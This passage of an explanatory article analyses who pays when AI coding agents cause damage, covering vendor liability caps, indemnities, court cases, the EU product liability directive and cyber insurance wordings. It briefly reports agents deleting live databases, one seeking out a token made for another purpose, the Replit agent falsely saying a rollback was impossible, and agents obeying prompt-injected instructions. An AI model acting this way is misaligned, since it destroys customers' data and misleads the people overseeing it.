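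Vendors probably cover copyright claims, but not outages or deletions, because they can better predict and control the copyright risk. They choose the training data and can add filters that catch copied code, whereas the cost of an outage depends largely on the customer's systems, including whether the customer keeps backups. Cautious companies also would not buy an agent without a copyright indemnity, but vendors evidently sell plenty of agents without promising to pay for deletions.

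### What customers promise vendors

Customers also give indemnities, and the cap does not limit what they owe under those indemnities. Anthropic's terms require a customer to defend the company against third parties' claims related to the customer's inputs and data, or to use that breaks Anthropic's usage policy or certain other rules. Anysphere's terms require the same for claims that the customer's data infringes intellectual property and for claims related to any use of the service that breaches the agreement.

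The word "related" could leave a software company paying for Anthropic's defence. Suppose the company gives Claude Code access to its clients' records, the agent destroys them and a client sues Anthropic directly. Anthropic could argue that the claim relates to data the company provided, so the company must pay. The company could reply that the claim is about how the agent behaved. The indemnity does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of the agreement or violation of law, but that list does not expressly include ordinary carelessness.

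OpenAI's version is broader in that customers must cover third-party claims related to any application they build with OpenAI's services, even if they have broken no rule. If a company built a booking app on OpenAI's API and a clinic sued OpenAI because the app had failed, the company would have to pay. The clause probably would not cover an app that Codex helped to write but that does not use OpenAI's services when it runs.

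A coding agent can also cause an unintended breach of contract. Anysphere forbids customers to send it data that falls under special rules, such as health records or payment-card details. An agent looking for the cause of a bug may read a test file containing real card numbers and send it to Anysphere as part of its normal work. That could put the customer in breach, and Anysphere's liability cap does not apply to breaches of this rule. The customer's liability to Anysphere might then be unlimited, while Anysphere's own liability was $24,000.

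Anysphere disclaims warranties on behalf of both itself and the companies that supply its AI models and cloud hosting, but it extends its liability limits only to its affiliates, which include SpaceXAI. A Cursor customer suing an outside model provider would therefore not face Anysphere's cap, but it would have no contract with that provider to sue on.

### What large customers negotiate

Customers who spend enough can negotiate the standard terms. Anysphere gives a signed order form priority over its standard agreement, so the parties can change the liability cap in the form. Anthropic's terms allow other amendments if both sides sign them. Some terms apply specifically to the US government. OpenAI's government terms bind a buyer only when it accepts an order form, while its standard agreement also binds anyone who clicks "I agree" or starts using the service. Anthropic's data-processing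 terms limit a federal agency's legal duties to those under federal law.

Commercial software buyers often ask for a separate, higher cap for data loss. A buyer might negotiate a $500,000 cap for data that a coding agent destroys and keep the normal cap for everything else. The buyer also needs to change any exclusion of lost data, because if a customer raised Anysphere's cap to $500,000 but left that exclusion untouched, the higher cap would apply to almost nothing.

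Customers may also want the vendor to accept responsibility for a particular failure, such as an agent ignoring a rule that blocks deletions. This is easier to negotiate than responsibility for every bad outcome, because the vendor can test the rule and both sides can check the logs. A promise to keep those logs is useful on its own, since without them the customer may be unable to show what the agent did.

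Service credits are discounts that a vendor gives on future bills when its service falls short of a promised level, often measured by how much of the month it was available. They would rarely help a customer whose agent deleted a database, because the service may have been running normally at the time. Even if the vendor did credit 10% of a $2,000 monthly bill, the customer would get $200 however much it had lost. OpenAI uses "service credits" to mean credits that customers buy in advance.

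Some business contracts require a supplier to carry insurance and show a certificate as proof. The business terms for Claude Code and Cursor do not require this of either side, so a customer that wants this requirement has to negotiate it. A certificate shows that a policy exists and usually states its limit, but it may not mention an exclusion for AI. Insurance does not normally raise the cap on a vendor's liability. A vendor with a $10 million liability policy and a $24,000 cap owes the customer at most $24,000 for an ordinary claim, and its insurer will not pay more than that.

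Once a vendor has agreed to a higher liability cap, insurance is most useful as proof that it could pay up to that cap. A small vendor that accepts liability of $1 million may be unable to pay it without a policy. The customer should therefore ask whether the policy covers damage caused by AI agents, as well as asking for a certificate that shows a high coverage limit.

These agreements are usually private, so it is unclear how often vendors of coding agents accept such changes. Most small businesses have no realistic chance to ask for them and accept the standard terms with a click.

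### Agencies that work on clients' systems

A web agency can owe its client a large sum but be able to claim very little from the vendor of its coding agent. Suppose an agency has paid $6,000 for a coding agent over the past year, and its contract with a retailer makes it liable for up to $250,000 of data loss. The agent deletes the retailer's product database, causing a $180,000 loss for which the agency is liable under that contract.

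The agency owes the retailer $180,000 and can recover at most $6,000 from the vendor, so it must cover at least $174,000 itself. The vendor may argue that it owes nothing because the payment to the retailer is an indirect loss or results from lost data. Neither the vendor nor the retailer is bound by the agency's contract with the other.

The agency could ask the retailer to accept a cap that matches the vendor's, but few clients would accept a $6,000 limit on a supplier's liability for destroying their database. A more realistic agreement would divide the risk according to who controls it. The retailer might be responsible for keeping backups that the agent cannot reach, while the agency accepts liability for restoring from them and for using the agent only with permissions the retailer has approved.

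The agency should also tell the retailer that it is using a coding agent. If the retailer learns this only after an accident, it may claim that the agency broke a promise about subcontractors, security or data access. If an employee installs a new agent on a personal plan, the agency may have neither the retailer's consent nor a business contract with the vendor. Any remaining loss would fall on the agency, or on its technology liability policy if the policy covers it.

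### Are low caps reasonable?

Liability caps keep coding agents cheap. If one customer in 200 suffered a $150,000 loss each year, a vendor would need an average of $750 a year from every customer to cover those losses in full, before legal costs. That is over three times the price of a $20-a-month subscription. Unless the vendor could identify its riskier customers, someone building a hobby website would help pay for a bank's outages. Anysphere tells individual users that it would not offer Cursor to them without these limits.

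Customers also control much of the risk. They choose what the agent can reach, whether a person approves its commands and where the backups are. In the accident that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, the choice of test database determined whether live records were at risk. Only the customer can know beforehand how much a deletion would cost. If the vendor paid for all damage, some customers would take less care, as they might with generous insurance.

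However, the vendor has control over the agent that its customers lack. It designs the agent, chooses the default settings and decides which commands the agent must ask permission to run. It can also learn from failures across thousands of companies, while each customer sees only its own. Customers can keep an agent away from their live databases, but they cannot make the model better at telling a live database from a test one.

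A low cap weakens the vendor's financial incentive to use that power. Suppose a $1 million improvement would prevent 100 accidents, each costing a different customer $150,000, for a total of $15 million. If the cap is a year's fees and those customers pay an average of $2,400 a year, the vendor would owe at most $240,000 even if every customer won. The improvement would cost the vendor more than it saved in liability, even though it would prevent much larger losses to customers.

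A vendor may still act to protect its reputation. Replit and Railway both added safeguards after their widely publicized accidents, although neither appears to have paid damages. A vendor has less reason to respond to a complaint that gets little publicity.

A better division of liability would keep the ordinary cap when an agent uses access that the customer chose to give it, and set a much higher cap when a safeguard the vendor has documented fails. OpenAI and Anysphere already promise that their products will work broadly as documented, so they have accepted the principle, but not enough liability to make breaking that promise expensive.

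## When does the law override those terms?

Courts rarely set aside a liability cap between two businesses unless the vendor acted recklessly or local law requires standard terms to be reasonable. The cap does not bind clients or strangers, who never agreed to it, but in many countries they cannot sue for purely financial losses, such as sales lost in an outage. New EU rules will hold software makers liable for some damage, mainly to private individuals, even if the makers were careful.

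### When a customer can escape the cap

American courts usually hold businesses to the liability caps they accepted, but make exceptions for serious misconduct. In New York, a clause that excludes liability or limits it to a nominal sum does not protect a company that was grossly negligent. The state's highest court applied this rule in *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), where an alarm company's dispatcher had ignored signals from a burning skyscraper. The court described gross negligence as reckless indifference to the rights of others. California's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, although businesses can still limit them for an ordinary breach of contract.

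A court may therefore lift a cap even if the contract, like Anthropic's, has no exception for gross negligence. But the customer has to show that people at the vendor were reckless, and a reckless-looking command from the agent does not prove that. Better evidence would be that the vendor read many user reports of failing deny rules, ignored them, and kept advertising the rules.

Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against the security company CrowdStrike shows how much money can depend on this point. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers around the world, and Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. Delta puts its loss at more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers have said the contract limits the company's liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, partly because Delta alleged that testing the update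 on a single computer would have revealed the error. A customer could make the same allegation about an untested change to a coding agent's permission system, although no coding agent caused the CrowdStrike outage.

British law gives business customers more help. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a supplier that relies on a cap in its standard terms must show that the cap was reasonable when the parties made the contract. The court considers, among other things, the supplier's resources and whether it could have bought insurance. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), faulty software led a council to overestimate its number of taxpayers and lose more than £1 million. The supplier had capped its liability at £100,000 but had £50 million of liability insurance, and the court refused to enforce the cap. A vendor's insurance does not raise its cap, but it can help a customer persuade a court not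 to enforce the cap. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap equal to the price of the software because two experienced companies had negotiated the contract. A small firm that clicked "I agree" looks more like the council than like those companies.

The Act generally does not apply if foreign law governs the contract, unless the vendor chose that law mainly to avoid the Act. A British company that accepts terms governed by the law of an American state may therefore lose the Act's protection.

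German courts don't let a vendor use standard terms to exclude liability for gross negligence, even against another business. Standard terms also can't cap liability for breaching a core duty below the typical, foreseeable loss. If a cap is too low, the court strikes it out rather than raising it, so the vendor can end up with no cap.

Consumers have the strongest protection. In the UK, an unfair term does not bind them. If a trader's digital product damages a consumer's device or files because the trader did not take reasonable care, the trader must repair the damage or pay compensation. But a consumer is someone acting mainly outside their trade or profession. Developers who use personal Claude plans to build a company's product have agreed to Anthropic's consumer terms, but that does not make them consumers in law.

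### The client and the economic loss rule

A client that loses a database usually has a contract with the business that ran the agent, and the client's best claim is under that contract. Many service contracts require reasonable care and skill. The client could argue that a careful contractor would not have given an agent the password to a live database, or would have kept a backup that the agent could not access. Any cap on liability in the contractor's own terms would apply if it passed the same fairness tests.

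The client has no contract with the vendor, so it would normally have to sue in negligence. It must show that the vendor owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. Claims often fail on the last requirement because of the economic loss rule, which usually prevents a victim from recovering financial loss in negligence unless it results from an injury or from damage to the victim's property.

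The English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972) shows which lost profits courts allow a claimant to recover. Contractors carelessly cut a power cable, and a steel factory had no electricity for over 14 hours. The factory recovered £368 for metal spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It could not recover another £1,767 of profit on four batches it would have melted if the power had stayed on, because that loss did not result from damage to its property.

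An outage caused by a coding agent mostly produces the second kind of loss. If an agent takes a booking service offline for 13 hours, the service's clients lose sales, but their property is undamaged. They probably cannot recover the lost sales by suing the vendor for negligence, however careless the vendor was.

Courts keep this rule because one failure can cost a huge number of people money. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a months-long gas leak drove thousands of residents from a Los Angeles suburb, and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court refused to let those businesses sue in negligence for lost income because it saw no sensible way to decide which of them should qualify. A failure at a large software company could affect many more businesses than the leak.

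The law may treat deleting a database differently from interrupting access to it. If a court treats the client's records as property, the client could claim the cost of restoring them and perhaps the resulting lost profit, like the profit on the spoiled metal. Courts have not agreed whether data is property for this purpose. Two clients who lost identical bookings could therefore have different rights if an agent deleted one client's records but only made the other's unreachable.

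Some courts also make an exception when the defendant's work was meant to affect a particular person. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the owner of an airport building hired a contractor to renovate it, and California's Supreme Court let the restaurant inside sue the contractor for income lost to delays. A freelancer whom an agency hires to rebuild one retailer's website is in a similar position to that contractor. The vendor of the freelancer's coding agent fits the exception much less well, since it may never have heard of the retailer.

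### The stranger

People outside a contract can sue most easily for physical harm. If faulty code made a medical device give the wrong dose, the injured patient could sue in negligence. The economic loss rule would not block the claim, and no company's liability cap would apply to it. The patient would still have to show which company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury.

Financial losses are much harder to recover. Volunteers who spend a week removing an agent's malicious code from their open-source project have lost time but may have suffered no damage to property. Victims of an intrusion may have a claim under computer-misuse statutes, but these often require that someone intended the access. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers intentional access without authorization, and intent is difficult to prove when an agent enters a system that no person told it to enter.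 People whose personal data leaks are in a better position under European data-protection law, which lets them claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss.

### Blaming the AI

A company sued over its agent's mistake might argue that the AI made the decision on its own. A Canadian tribunal rejected a version of this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada then refused the discount because its actual policy did not allow applications after purchase.

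Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Daly, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal decided the airline owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

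Moffatt's loss was purely financial, but he could recover it because courts make an exception for people who reasonably rely on a careless statement. A coding agent can also make false statements, such as the Replit agent's claim that a rollback was impossible. Someone who paid to rebuild records because of such a statement might have a case like Moffatt's, although a customer would first have to overcome the contract's warning not to rely on output.

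The decision carries little legal weight. It came from a small-claims tribunal that cannot bind other courts. In a mailing-list post titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. The case also concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information, whereas a coding agent can do damage without anyone relying on what it wrote.

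California enacted a broader rule in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor signed in October 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026). That wording covers the model provider, the vendor and the customer.

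The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The statute only prevents defendants from all blaming the agent and leaving the victim with nobody to sue. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable and blame one another. Liability caps still apply, because a vendor that invokes its cap is not arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The statute also leaves the economic loss rule in place.

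### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985 and expressly makes software a product, whether it runs in the cloud or on a user's device. It also treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A coding agent is therefore a product, and its vendor can be strictly liable for a defect, which means liable no matter how careful the vendor was.

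The victim must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must presume a defect if the victim shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage, or if the manufacturer fails to hand over relevant evidence after a court order. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that a defect was likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. The presumptions could matter a lot with coding agents, because the vendor may hold the only full record of what its model did.

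Contracts cannot reduce these rights, so a vendor's liability cap or a short deadline for suing has no effect against the injured person. Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Their claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as most vendors of coding agents are, its importer or authorised representative in the EU can also be liable.

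Most businesses cannot claim under these rules, because only natural persons (human beings) can do so. They can claim only for personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The European Parliament and Council excluded data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses it privately, but excluded physical property only if its owner uses it exclusively for work. Pure economic loss alone is not grounds for a claim.

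| Damage caused by a defective agent or app | Can the victim claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company's customer database disappears | No | The victim is a company and the data is professional |
| A freelancer loses files used for work and at home | No | Any professional use excludes the data |
| A family loses private photographs | Yes | A person has lost private data |
| The family restores the photographs free from a backup | Probably not | There may be no financial loss |
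| A freelancer's laptop, also used at home, is ruined | Yes, for the laptop | Mixed use does not exclude property |
| A shop loses sales during an outage | No | The victim is a business and the loss is purely financial |
| A patient is injured by faulty medical software | Yes | Personal injury counts wherever it happens |

The freelancer in the table could recover the price of the laptop but not the cost of the lost files, even if the files were worth far more.

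The directive may do more to create liability for the customers of coding agents than to compensate them. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian communications consultant who builds tools with Claude Code, warns in *Neue Produkthaftung* that small firms offering their own apps will count as manufacturers. A web agency could therefore be strictly liable for a bug that its coding agent wrote. The directive's definition of a manufacturer also includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so Januschewsky's argument that using software internally does not make a business its manufacturer is right only for software that the business bought. A shop that uses an agent to build its own warehouse software, and puts it into service, could be liable if the software injures a worker.

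Suppose an agency's app injures someone and the agency pays the victim $200,000. The agency might try to recover the money from the vendor of the coding agent that wrote the app. The vendor could argue that source code by itself is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. It could also rely on its $24,000 cap, because the ban on contractual limits protects only the injured person. The agency could therefore bear $176,000 or more of the loss. But an insurer that has compensated an injured person can take over that person's claim, which the cap cannot reduce.

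The new rules apply to products that companies put on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it in May. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software. A substantial modification can turn an existing product into a new one, but an ordinary update does not. It is unclear when an agent that went on sale in 2025 and has received weekly updates since would become a new product.

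A directive does not create claims between private parties until a country puts it into national law. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of all 27 member states by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and it covers apps, cloud services and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky. At least four countries are ready, and others may have finished since August, but some will miss the 9 December deadline. Until those countries pass their laws, victims there will have to rely on the old national law, which courts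 must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

National versions will also differ. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that Germany and several other countries let manufacturers escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. An AI vendor could use this defence to argue that no known test would have revealed a model's dangerous behaviour. Finland's draft omits the defence, so the same accident might lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

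A second EU law, the AI liability directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, including claims by companies. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return in October 2026, while centre-right members argued that the EU needed less regulation. Unless the EU revives the directive, a European business whose database an agent deletes will have to rely mainly on its contract and on national law.

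### The missing lawsuits

There appears to be no public lawsuit, and so no court ruling, over damage done by a coding agent. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, contacted lawyers, but he, Lemkin and Grigorev all got their data back, so they had much less to sue over.

The vendors' terms help explain the lack of public cases. Low liability caps make most claims too small to justify a lawsuit, and the arbitration that some vendors require is usually private, so there may be claims and settlements that outsiders don't know about. The first public case may well come from someone who isn't bound by any contract, or from a client suing the agency that ran the agent.

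### Why insurers dislike unsettled law

A liability insurer pays only when its policyholder is legally liable, so it has to predict court decisions as well as accidents. Suppose it insures a vendor with 1,000 customers, five of whom suffer a $150,000 outage each year. As in the earlier example, $130,000 of each loss is lost profit and $20,000 is repair costs. The five outages cost the insurer at most $100,000 if courts enforce the vendor's terms, and up to $750,000 if they don't.

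An insurer that thought the two outcomes equally likely might charge $425,000 plus expenses. That would be more than four times what it needed if the terms held, and little more than half of what it needed if they failed. Insuring more vendors would not solve the problem. Accidents tend to average out over many policies, but a ruling by a state's highest court could make the same kind of clause unenforceable in all the vendors' contracts at once. Such a ruling would normally apply to contracts already signed, and the insurer would already have set its premiums.

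Delay makes this worse because a bug in code written this year could injure someone in 2030, and the victim could still have three years to sue under the EU rules. The insurer must set a price now for a claim that a court might decide in 2034 under principles that do not yet exist. Nicolas expects that courts will have to decide when a software fault entitles someone to compensation at all. The European Commission must review the directive by late 2030 and consider whether manufacturers can get product liability insurance.

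A ruling that vendors must pay when a documented safeguard fails could make this cover easier to buy. Premiums would rise, but insurers could estimate how often safeguards fail and charge accordingly.

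## Do cyber and technology liability policies pay when nobody broke in?

Cyber policies can pay for a coding agent's mistake, but usually only if the business has bought cover for accidental system failures. A policy that covers only break-ins probably won't pay when an agent deletes data using a valid password. Technology liability policies cover claims from clients, so they don't pay when a business damages only its own systems.

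### What triggers a cyber policy

A cyber policy is a set of separate promises, and a business has only the ones it paid for. Each promise has a trigger, the event that must happen before the insurer owes anything. Tokio Marine HCC's *CyberGuard Plus Policy* (2026), a specimen for British businesses, is a useful example because it defines accidents as well as attacks.

Tokio Marine HCC defines a security breach mainly as "unauthorised access to, or unauthorised use of, an Insured Computer System". Its definition also covers malicious code, denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic that overwhelm a system) and the loss of an unsecured laptop holding private information. An older form on ePerils' website (2016) defines a security failure more broadly, as "a failure or violation of the security of a Computer System". Neither definition obviously includes an accident in which security worked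 normally.

System failure cover matters more for coding agents. Tokio Marine HCC defines operational system failure as an "unplanned outage, interruption, failure, suspension or degradation of service" on the customer's own system. The definition gives administrative and programming errors as examples of causes but does not limit the cover to them, so the cover does not require an attacker. Outages that outsiders cause fall under malicious system failure, a separate cover with its own limit.

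Dependent business interruption cover replaces income a business loses because a supplier's system failed. Under this policy, the supplier must have suffered an attack or accidental damage to its equipment, or made a mistake in running its system.

Data recovery cover pays the cost of restoring or recreating data destroyed by a system failure, not the value of the data. If nobody can recreate the data, the insurer pays only what the customer spent before finding that out.

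Other insurers combine these triggers differently. Corvus Insurance covers outages and lost data caused by "Administrative Error". A Beazley (2021) form covers lost income after either a security breach or a system failure, but the data recovery clause in Beazley's online policy guide requires a security breach. The main cover in Hiscox's *Cyber Coverage Part* (2019) applies only after a data breach, security failure or extortion threat.

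| Wording | Lost income after an agent's mistake | Restoring data after an agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Tokio Marine HCC | Yes, if the customer's own system goes down | Yes, if a system failure destroyed the data |
| Corvus Insurance | Yes, if the mistake counts as administrative error or accidental damage | Yes, if the mistake counts as administrative error |
| Beazley | Yes, if the mistake counts as a system failure | Not without a security breach |
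| Hiscox, main cover | Not without a breach, security failure or threat | Not without a breach, security failure or threat |

Two businesses with "cyber insurance" could therefore get opposite answers after the same accident, and neither answer would depend on whether AI was involved.

### An agent deletes data it could reach

Suppose a shop's coding agent deletes the live order database with a password the shop gave it. The insurer can say there was no security breach because the agent had permission to access the database. The shop could reply that the use was unauthorised because nobody asked for a deletion. That argument would be stronger for PocketOS, whose agent went looking for a token that Crane had created for another purpose, than for Grigorev, who had let his agent run the tool that destroyed his database. But the insurer could still point out that both the agent and the token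 were PocketOS's own.

A claim for operational system failure is easier to make. If the deletion takes the shop's website offline, the unplanned outage may be enough. Ropes & Gray argues that an AI system's erroneous output will not usually trigger a cyber policy because it is an operational error rather than a security incident. That is true of the Hiscox main cover but too pessimistic for a policy that expressly covers operational errors.

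Even so, the shop could have trouble recovering the cost of restoring its data. Tokio Marine HCC covers data that a system failure destroyed. Here the agent destroyed the data before the outage began, so the insurer could argue that the failure did not cause the loss. The shop would answer that the deletion was itself a system failure. The Corvus wording avoids this dispute by covering data lost as a direct result of an administrative error, but the shop would still have to show that an agent's error counts as an administrative error.

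Where the database is hosted could matter even more. Tokio Marine HCC's operational system failure cover applies only to systems that the customer operates and either owns or leases. A database at a cloud host may not qualify, especially if the host runs it. The customer would then need the cover for dependent failures, which requires an attack on the host, damage to its equipment or a mistake by the host. None of these has clearly happened when a customer's agent sends a valid command and the host executes it.

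A company in PocketOS's position could therefore find that neither cover pays. It might argue that the host made an operational mistake by deleting volumes immediately, or that the volume was "electronic media" that suffered accidental damage. Both arguments are plausible, but a business would do better to ask, before buying the policy, whether the insurer treats a cloud database as the customer's own system.

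The policy's privacy cover may also apply. Its definition of a privacy breach includes "the inability to access or failure to provide Private Information", and private information includes confidential material that the business holds for others. Deleting a client's records could therefore count as a privacy breach even if nobody broke in and no data leaked. The insurer would then pay for legal advice and for notifying the people affected, but not for the lost income. A sample small-business policy from Chubb also covers the cost of responding to an insured's failure to properly handle, store or protect certain information.

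Runaway usage is harder to insure. Tokio Marine HCC covers inflated cloud bills only when a fraudster has run them up after a security breach, so it would not cover the bill from an agent that ran more often than its owner intended.

Shutting down a system to stop an agent could also jeopardize coverage. The policy covers a deliberate shutdown if an executive reasonably believes it is necessary to limit the harm from a security breach. If a manager takes the website offline because an agent is deleting records, the insurer could argue that there was no breach and that the outage was no longer unplanned. The manager should still take the site offline to avoid losing more data.

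### An agent follows hidden instructions

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker may never access the victim's system directly, because the agent does the damage using its own valid password. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They treat it as an open question whether prompt injection is unauthorised access to a computer system.

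The insurer could argue that the attacker never gained access and only deceived an agent that had it, much as a fraudulent email deceives an employee. The policyholder could reply that the attacker used the system through the agent without permission, which is "unauthorised use" even if it is not unauthorised access. The policyholder seems to have the better argument, because the wording covers both and does not require the attacker to log in.

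Under the Tokio Marine HCC policy, it may not matter whether planting the instructions counts as access. Malicious system failure includes outages caused by "any other malicious or unauthorised act by a Third Party", and planting the instructions is a malicious act either way. A customer with both kinds of system failure cover could claim for the outage even if nobody established whether the agent was tricked or made a mistake. Under a policy like the Hiscox main cover, payment could depend on which of the two happened.

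Insurers have less to dispute when the agent leaks data than when it deletes data. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, a guide for businesses, classifies a chatbot's disclosure of customer information after a prompt injection as primarily a cyber claim. It advises buyers to check that the policy covers malicious computer acts and privacy liability.

Customers must also prove what happened. Tokio Marine HCC requires "clear evidence" that the loss resulted directly from the event that triggers the cover. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory, and notes that reconstructing what it did and why was not straightforward. A company that keeps its agent's commands but not the web pages the agent read could prove a deletion without being able to prove that an attack through one of those pages caused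 it.

### The model provider has an outage

If the model behind a coding agent goes offline for a day and the customer's developers just write code more slowly, the customer probably has no claim. Tokio Marine HCC's dependent cover requires an actual interruption of the customer's business, and the policy excludes losses from reduced productivity. A company whose own product calls the model with every use has a much better claim, because the outage stops its sales.

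The cause of the outage matters too. If the provider's staff released a faulty update, that is an operational mistake and the dependent cover should apply. If the service failed because too many people used it at once, the insurer could argue that nobody made a mistake.

Customers of an agent such as Cursor face another obstacle because they may have no contract with the model provider. Under Beazley's guidance, an outage at a company the policyholder has no contract with does not trigger the cover. Tokio Marine HCC does not expressly require a contract for cloud services, but the provider must supply computing resources to the customer. A model provider that sells to Cursor's maker arguably supplies those resources to the maker instead.

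Tokio Marine HCC also excludes regional or wider failures of utilities and infrastructure, and gives electricity, telephone and internet service as examples. AI models are not among them, but an insurer that received thousands of claims after one provider's outage would have a strong incentive to argue that the model had become infrastructure.

### The waiting period

Cyber insurers do not pay for income lost in the first hours of an outage. This waiting period is often 6 to 12 hours, so they pay nothing for many short outages. Suppose an outage lasts 13 hours and costs a shop $10,000 of profit an hour. With an 8-hour waiting period, the shop bears the first $80,000 and can claim the remaining $50,000.

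The retention can reduce the payment further, depending on how the policy combines it with the waiting period. The form on ePerils counts the loss during the waiting hours towards the retention. If L is the total lost income, W the part lost during the waiting period and R the retention, and the loss is below the limit, the insurer pays

L − max(R, W)

With a $50,000 retention, the shop receives $130,000 − $80,000 = $50,000. If the policy instead applied the full retention after the waiting period, the shop would receive $130,000 − $80,000 − $50,000 = $0. The Tokio Marine HCC policy is unclear about which calculation applies. Under one clause, the insurer pays above the retention "or" after the waiting period, but another clause requires the customer to pay the retention before the insurer pays anything.

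A waiting period can prevent a policy from paying for income lost when a coding agent causes an outage. An agent can delete a database in seconds, but if the owner restores it from a backup within a few hours, all the lost income falls within the waiting period. The waiting period does not apply to Tokio Marine HCC's data recovery cover, so the owner could still claim restoration costs above the retention.

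### Older exclusions that could apply

Some exclusions that insurers wrote for people and ordinary software could also affect claims about coding agents.

Tokio Marine HCC excludes deliberate or dishonest acts by an insured. The policy's insureds include "any agent or independent contractor" under the company's supervision, but "agent" there almost certainly means a person or company that acts for another. An insurer would therefore struggle to apply the exclusion to a coding agent that deliberately ran a destructive command. The exclusion also does not apply to any insured who did not take part in the act or know about it. It could more plausibly apply to an employee who deliberately removed every safeguard, though choosing a risky setting is very different from intending to lose the data.

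The policy also excludes losses that result "solely from routine maintenance, software updates" or obsolete systems. Coding agents do a lot of routine maintenance, so an insurer could invoke this exclusion when an agent wipes a server while updating it. The word "solely" should help the customer, because the agent's mistake also contributed to the loss. But business interruption cover does not pay for finding and fixing the faulty code.

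Some older policies were stricter about poor maintenance. In 2015, the insurer Columbia Casualty sued Cottage Health, a California hospital group, to recover about $4.1 million it had paid to settle claims over leaked patient records. It argued that Cottage Health had not kept up the security practices described in its application. The court dismissed the case because the two sides had to try mediation first, so it did not decide whether the policy excluded the claim. A company that tells its insurer that a person approves every production change, then lets an agent make changes without approval, could face the same argument.

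The exclusions for professional services and contracts matter most to agencies. Tokio Marine HCC does not cover claims that a client brings over the insured company's professional work, or liability that exists only because the company accepted it in a contract. If a web agency's coding agent deletes a retailer's product database, the retailer's claim is likely to fall under these exclusions. An exception for broken promises to protect private information might help if the database held confidential records. Otherwise, the agency needs a technology liability policy.

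### What a technology liability policy adds

A technology liability policy covers claims that a technology product or service failed, even if there was no security breach. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes it as cover for negligent acts, errors or omissions in providing those products or services. If the agency owes the retailer $180,000 and has a $25,000 retention, the insurer would pay $155,000 for a covered claim, subject to the limit.

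The policy does not pay for the agency's own lost income or for restoring its own files. A shop that uses a coding agent only on its own website has no client to make a claim, so this policy would pay it nothing after a deletion. An agency with only a cyber policy might recover its own losses but have to pay the retailer out of its own funds. A business that works on both its own and clients' systems may need both policies.

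Insurance specialists disagree about how well the older policies fit AI. According to Carrier Management, a report by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and Armilla AI, which sells AI insurance, argues that insurers designed technology liability policies for predictable failures such as bugs, outages and configuration mistakes, whereas AI models are probabilistic. Ropes & Gray adds that most of the wording assumes a human decision-maker and may not clearly cover a system that acts without direct human input.

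These concerns are weaker for coding agents than for most other AI. When an agent breaks a client's system, the result is usually a bug, an outage or a configuration mistake, which the policies were designed to cover. The client can also blame a human decision, such as giving the agent the password to the live system. Fenwick notes that cover usually depends on the kind of claim the client brings rather than on the technology behind it. The risk that the policy won't pay is greater if the insurer has added an exclusion that names AI.

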